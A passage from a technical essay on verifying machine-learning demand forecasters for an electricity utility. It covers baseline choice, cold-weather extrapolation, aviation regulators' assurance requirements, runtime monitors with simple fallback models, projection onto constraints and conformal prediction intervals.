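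The size of the gain depends on the reference forecast, as *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) points out for another family of pretrained forecasters. A common reference repeats old readings. Suppose repeating yesterday's consumption gives an average error of 25 kWh for an office, because consumption on Monday is very different from Sunday, while repeating last week's gives 13 kWh. A model with an error of 10 kWh then reduces the first error by 60% but the second by only 23%. Many utilities could try repeating last week's readings before training a model.

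### Extreme hours

Most of these benchmarks rank models by error over all test cases, but the ranking can change on the few very cold mornings that matter most to a grid operator. Tree-based models such as CatBoost give the same prediction beyond the range of their training data as at its edge. Suppose the lowest temperature in twelve weeks of autumn data is −15 °C and each degree of cold adds 5 kWh of demand. The trees will forecast 50 kWh too little at −25 °C. A linear model or a ReLU network continues the slope and may get it right, although it will overshoot if the heating is already at full power.

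Random test splits hide this problem, because they put cold hours in both the training and the test data. *Beyond IID* recommends temporal splits when a model will predict the future, and a utility would also need to score the coldest hours separately. Weather inputs also matter, because the basic form of DLinear uses only past consumption, so its forecast can't account for a cold front before the load starts to rise.

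The cost of larger errors also depends on whether buildings err together. Suppose forecasts for a thousand buildings each have a standard error of 10 kWh, and the operator holds enough reserve to cover a shortfall in 99% of hours. With normally distributed errors, the reserve must be 2.33 times the standard error of the total:

| Errors across buildings | Standard error of the total | Reserve | Extra reserve if errors are 10% larger |
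|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 316 kWh | 737 kWh | 74 kWh |
| All moving together | 10,000 kWh | 23,300 kWh | 2,330 kWh |

Losing 10% of accuracy matters little if the additional errors cancel out between buildings. They won't cancel if the model is too simple to describe how buildings respond to severe cold, because it will underestimate many buildings on the same morning. A complex model trained without data from such mornings may do the same.

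### Images and raw sensor data

Simple models lose a lot of accuracy on images, as the gap between convex gated networks and deep networks on CIFAR-10 showed. Rudin agrees that complex networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in these tasks. For example, the correct label for a given picture of a chair never varies. A flexible enough model can therefore keep improving, while a simple model retains all the error caused by its poor fit.

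Rudin argues that image classifiers can still be interpretable. One design compares parts of a bird photograph with typical parts of known species, such as a blue jay's head, and Rudin reports that it was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. But a deep network computes the features used in those comparisons, so the design is no easier to verify, even though it is easier to understand.

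Raw sensor data raise a similar difficulty. An engineer can often reduce thousands of vibration or voltage readings to a few meaningful numbers, such as the strongest frequency, and then use a simple model. The utility's eight inputs are already numbers like these. With raw signals, the program that computes these numbers becomes part of the predictor, and a proof about the simple model alone doesn't cover how a faulty reading would change them.

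## What assessors ask for, and guarantees placed around an unverified model

Whether a utility should accept even a small loss of accuracy depends on what an assessor would demand of the more accurate model. Aviation regulators have written detailed demands of this kind, so their texts are a useful test of the case for simple models. The texts also allow for leaving the complex model unverified and building a guarantee around it.

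### What aviation regulators ask for

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with non-binding guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them by September. In June 2026 the agency released a draft update of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

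Five objectives in the 2024 paper bear on the choice between simple and complex models. The right-hand column is an assessment and not part of EASA's text:

| What the engineer must provide | What a small convex model offers |
|---|---|
| Evidence that training is reproducible | A second solver run reaches the same objective value, if the engineer saves the random gates |
| An analysis of how changes in data, labels, starting weights or tuning affect training | No dependence on starting weights, but the data still matter |
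| A numerical bound on the gap between training error and error on new data | A tighter bound |
| Checks that the trained model is stable across its whole operating domain | A computable L_δ, because the network is small |
| Checks of robustness at edge cases and on unfamiliar inputs | No clear advantage |

EASA comes closest to favouring simple models in its advice on reproducible training. Engineers usually pick the model with the lowest validation error, but they may choose a simpler one that still meets the accuracy requirement. EASA's reasons are that simpler models are usually easier to train, may generalise better and are easier to explain. EASA permits simple models but does not prefer them, and it does not list easier verification among its reasons.

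EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness, but in 2024 it considered them limited to local evaluations. Computing L_δ for a small network instead covers every permitted input. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes two properties for networks that stand in for another model: monotonicity in some inputs, and an output that stays within set limits when the inputs change by up to 5%.

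The requirement for a numerical bound seems to favour simple models more strongly. One formula in the concept paper limits the gap between training error and error on new data to:

√((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/η)) / N)

Here d measures how flexible the type of model is, N is the number of training samples and η is the chance that the bound fails. A linear classifier that uses eight inputs to predict whether a building's demand will exceed a limit has d = 9. With 2,016 independent hourly samples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 17 percentage points. With d = 1,000, the bound is 83 points, which is too loose to be useful.

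But EASA also notes that a large test set can give a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. With 2,016 independent test hours, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between test error and true error to 2.7 percentage points for any fixed model. An engineer with enough test data therefore doesn't need a simple model to get a useful bound.

### A joint standard and a first approval

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised models trained before deployment and excludes functions at levels A and B, where a failure would be most serious. EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, with publication planned for the end of December 2026. How much evidence the standard requires depends on how much harm a failure could do, and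 a small convex network gets no exemption for its size.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that the US regulator, the FAA, is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model. The FAA has described six characteristics that engineers should provide evidence on, including expected error and sensitivity to input changes. Reproducible convex training is evidence about the process, which counts for more in Europe, whereas a proof that L_δ is small is evidence about the deployed model, however the engineer trained it.

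The FAA has agreed on a way to show compliance for one neural network, a compact one from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function with little effect on safety. Its submission described the network, the training data and process, and the test results. The case is encouraging for small networks, but it doesn't show that a larger one would have failed.

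Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call testing on its own insufficient for more critical functions. After n independent hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour therefore takes three million failure-free hours, or 342 years of data from one building. Software engineers also measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can exercise every neuron in a network to some degree.

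The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, and a demand forecast may or may not qualify. The act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't require simple models, and it lets engineers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. In nuclear power, a report published by the UK regulator, ONR, warns that tests may miss edge cases in poorly behaved AI models, and it calls for monitors that limit AI systems. In aviation, EASA also expects extra safety measures when engineers can't fully explain a model.

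### A monitor with a simple fallback

Let f be an accurate, unverified forecaster and g a simple, verified one, such as a linear model. The engineer picks a margin m. Each hour, the program computes both forecasts and checks whether:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ m

If the unverified model's forecast f(x) is within m of the fallback forecast g(x), the system uses f(x). Otherwise, it uses g(x). The utility therefore receives a forecast within m of g(x) for every input and any f. If g(x) stays between 50 and 450 kWh and m is 50 kWh, that forecast stays between 0 and 500 kWh.

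The monitor also limits the worst-case output change. Two inputs at most δ apart give outputs that can't differ by more than:

L_δ of g + 2m

Suppose a one-degree error moves g by 5 kWh. With a margin of 20 kWh, the same error can move the guarded forecast by at most 45 kWh, even if f is a network with billions of weights. But if the specification allows only 10 kWh, this argument works only if the margin is 2.5 kWh or less. The accurate model can then correct the simple one by at most 2.5 kWh, so the utility might as well use the simple one alone.

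When f drifts just past the margin, switching to g makes the output jump by m. Moving f to the nearest edge of the band instead avoids the jump and gives the same guarantees.

The main weakness is that the monitor replaces f's forecast when f is right and g is wrong. On a very cold morning, g might forecast 300 kWh and f 420, while true demand is 410, so f's error is only 10 kWh. With a margin of 50 kWh, falling back to g gives 300, an error of 110, and moving f to the nearest edge of the band gives 350, an error of 60. If true demand always lay within the band, moving f to the edge could never increase the error, so this guard works best where the simple model is already fairly accurate.

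The two models can also fail together. If a temperature sensor gets stuck at 15 °C in January, both forecasts will be too low, and if they agree, the monitor will accept them.

Other monitors inspect the inputs and switch to a fallback when they look unfamiliar. A range check is easy to verify but misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as −20 °C in July. A learned monitor could catch those, but it is one more unverified model. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs to estimate how likely an image was, and the networks rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs.

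False alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one forecast in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 95% of bad forecasts and 2% of good ones. In a year it flags about 8 bad forecasts and 175 good ones. These false alarms do little harm in forecasting. If the fallback's average error is 3 kWh higher, they add 0.06 kWh to the overall average error. They would do much more harm if the fallback were to stop using the batteries.

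A controller needs a monitor that acts early enough. Suppose a battery must always hold 20 kWh in reserve and can discharge up to 50 kWh in an hour. If the monitor checks once an hour, it has to take over whenever the charge is below 70 kWh, because the charge could fall below 20 kWh by the next check. The engineer has to show that the reserve and discharge figures are right, but doesn't have to verify the controller.

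### Projecting forecasts onto allowed values

A projection replaces the model's output with the closest one that satisfies the limits. For a single forecast this means clipping, as when a program replaces negative consumption with zero. Limits that link several forecasts require a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖ŷ − f(x)‖² over all lists of forecasts ŷ that satisfy the limits

If the limits are convex, such as a maximum change from one hour to the next, a solver can find the answer quickly. The limits then hold for every input, unlike constraints imposed during convex training, which hold only at the training samples.

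Projecting forecasts onto a convex set also can't increase their Euclidean distance from the true values, provided the true values satisfy the limits. Suppose two buildings share a connection that can deliver 500 kWh in an hour, and the model forecasts 300 and 250 kWh. The projection subtracts 25 from each, giving 275 and 225. If the true values are 300 and 200, the distance falls from 50 to about 35. But the first building's forecast, which was correct, is now 25 kWh too low, because the projection splits the reduction equally regardless of which forecast was wrong.

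Projecting onto a fixed convex set never moves two outputs further apart, so it can't make the model less stable. Projecting onto a nonconvex set can separate close outputs. For example, if a machine is either off or uses between 20 and 50 kWh, a forecast of 9.9 kWh becomes 0 and one of 10.1 kWh becomes 20.

Projection can make a correct forecast wrong if the limits are wrong. An engineer might set the maximum hourly rise at 40 kWh because the records contain nothing higher. If all the heating starts at once after a power cut and demand rises by 90 kWh, projection would spoil a correct forecast of that rise. Projection can also hide a fault by turning a forecast of −500 kWh into a plausible 0. The program should therefore record how far it moved each forecast and raise an alarm when the correction is large.

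### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each forecast, with a stated chance that the interval contains the true value. It treats the model as a black box. The engineer sets aside some recorded hours that played no part in training or tuning, called the calibration set, and measures the model's absolute error in each. Suppose there are 19 errors, sorted here in kWh:

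1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 21, 35

For n calibration errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method takes the error at this rank, rounded up:

(n + 1) · (1 − α)

For 90% coverage, this is 20 · 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 21 kWh. If the model forecasts 300 kWh for a new hour, the interval is 279 to 321 kWh.

The proof assumes that the new hour is exchangeable with the calibration hours, meaning that every ordering of the 20 hours is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. For 95% coverage, the method uses the largest calibration error, 35 kWh. For 99%, it would need a 20th calibration error, but there are only 19, so the interval is infinite. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 calibration hours.

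This argument doesn't depend on the model's structure, so the guarantee holds for a linear model, a deep network or a forecaster that always predicts 500 kWh. Accuracy affects only the width of the intervals, which are narrower when the model's errors are smaller. Simplicity has no value of its own here, and a more accurate complex model is the better choice.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and over new inputs. With only 19 calibration hours, about one set in twenty gives a true coverage below 77%. And if 2% of hours are extremely cold, the intervals could miss every one of them, cover 92% of the others and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating separately on cold hours can guarantee 90% average coverage for that group with only nine such hours. But no method can guarantee coverage at every exact temperature without making assumptions about the data or using intervals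 too wide to be useful.

Drift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If errors follow a normal distribution and their spread grows by half in winter, 90% intervals calibrated in autumn cover only 73% of winter hours. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) measured a milder loss on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, where intervals with a 90% target covered about 85% of outcomes. Shuffling the data, which removes drift, restored coverage to about 90%. On the original data, giving recent errors more weight raised coverage to about 89%.

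Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust α after every outcome instead. For a 90% target, the rule is:

new α = old α + γ · (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers α, which widens the next interval. With γ = 0.005, the rule guarantees that the share of misses over a year of hourly forecasts is within about 2 percentage points of 10%, however the data change. But the rule widens intervals only after misses, so its intervals may be too narrow in the first hours of an ice storm. A utility that forecasts a week ahead would also receive each correction a week late.

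### Conformal verification of large networks

Conformal prediction can also replace part of a proof. The verifier NNV added a conformal mode in 2025 to handle larger networks, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. The mode draws random inputs from the permitted set and trains a simpler model to approximate the network. It then uses fresh random inputs to bound the difference between the two, widens the simpler model's output range by that bound, and checks whether the widened range meets the specification.

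Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. The network met all three specifications, and each check took 111 to 132 seconds. The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of random inputs give outputs inside the computed range. The computation grows with the time the network takes to make a prediction, not with the number of unstable neurons.

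Exchangeability holds here because the computer draws all the inputs itself. But the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way, and an attacker would look for the exceptions. The method is also closer to testing than the word "verification" suggests. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 calibration samples per specification. For a single specification, an engineer who draws 6,905 random inputs and finds no violation can claim the same confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs satisfy it. The conformal mode's advantage is that its computed range can be used in further analysis.

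### Where the burden of proof goes

A model does not need to be simple if a program can check each output before anyone acts on it. Suppose a complex model proposes a battery schedule for the next day. A few lines of code can check that the charge never falls below the reserve and that the power never exceeds the limit, and a standard schedule can replace any schedule that fails. The assessor then needs evidence about the checker, the standard schedule and the battery data. EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. These tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

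Nobody can check a forecast this way, because the true demand is unknown until the hour has passed. A guard can keep the forecast within limits or close to a simpler model, but it can't show that the forecast is right. The engineer must instead justify the physical limits, the simple model and its margin, or the assumption that new data resemble the calibration data.

Aviation regulators don't automatically give credit for a guard either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the required level of assurance merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to show in the safety assessment that the guard prevents the dangerous failures.

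The utility would need little computation to verify a linear guard, because its L_δ comes from a formula instead of a search. Verifying a thousand linear guards around a pretrained forecaster could therefore take less work than verifying a thousand convex networks, and the guards would allow more accurate forecasts in ordinary weeks. The linear models are most likely to be wrong on the coldest mornings, and the utility would have to choose between a wide margin, which gives a weak guarantee, and a narrow one, which would override the better forecast.
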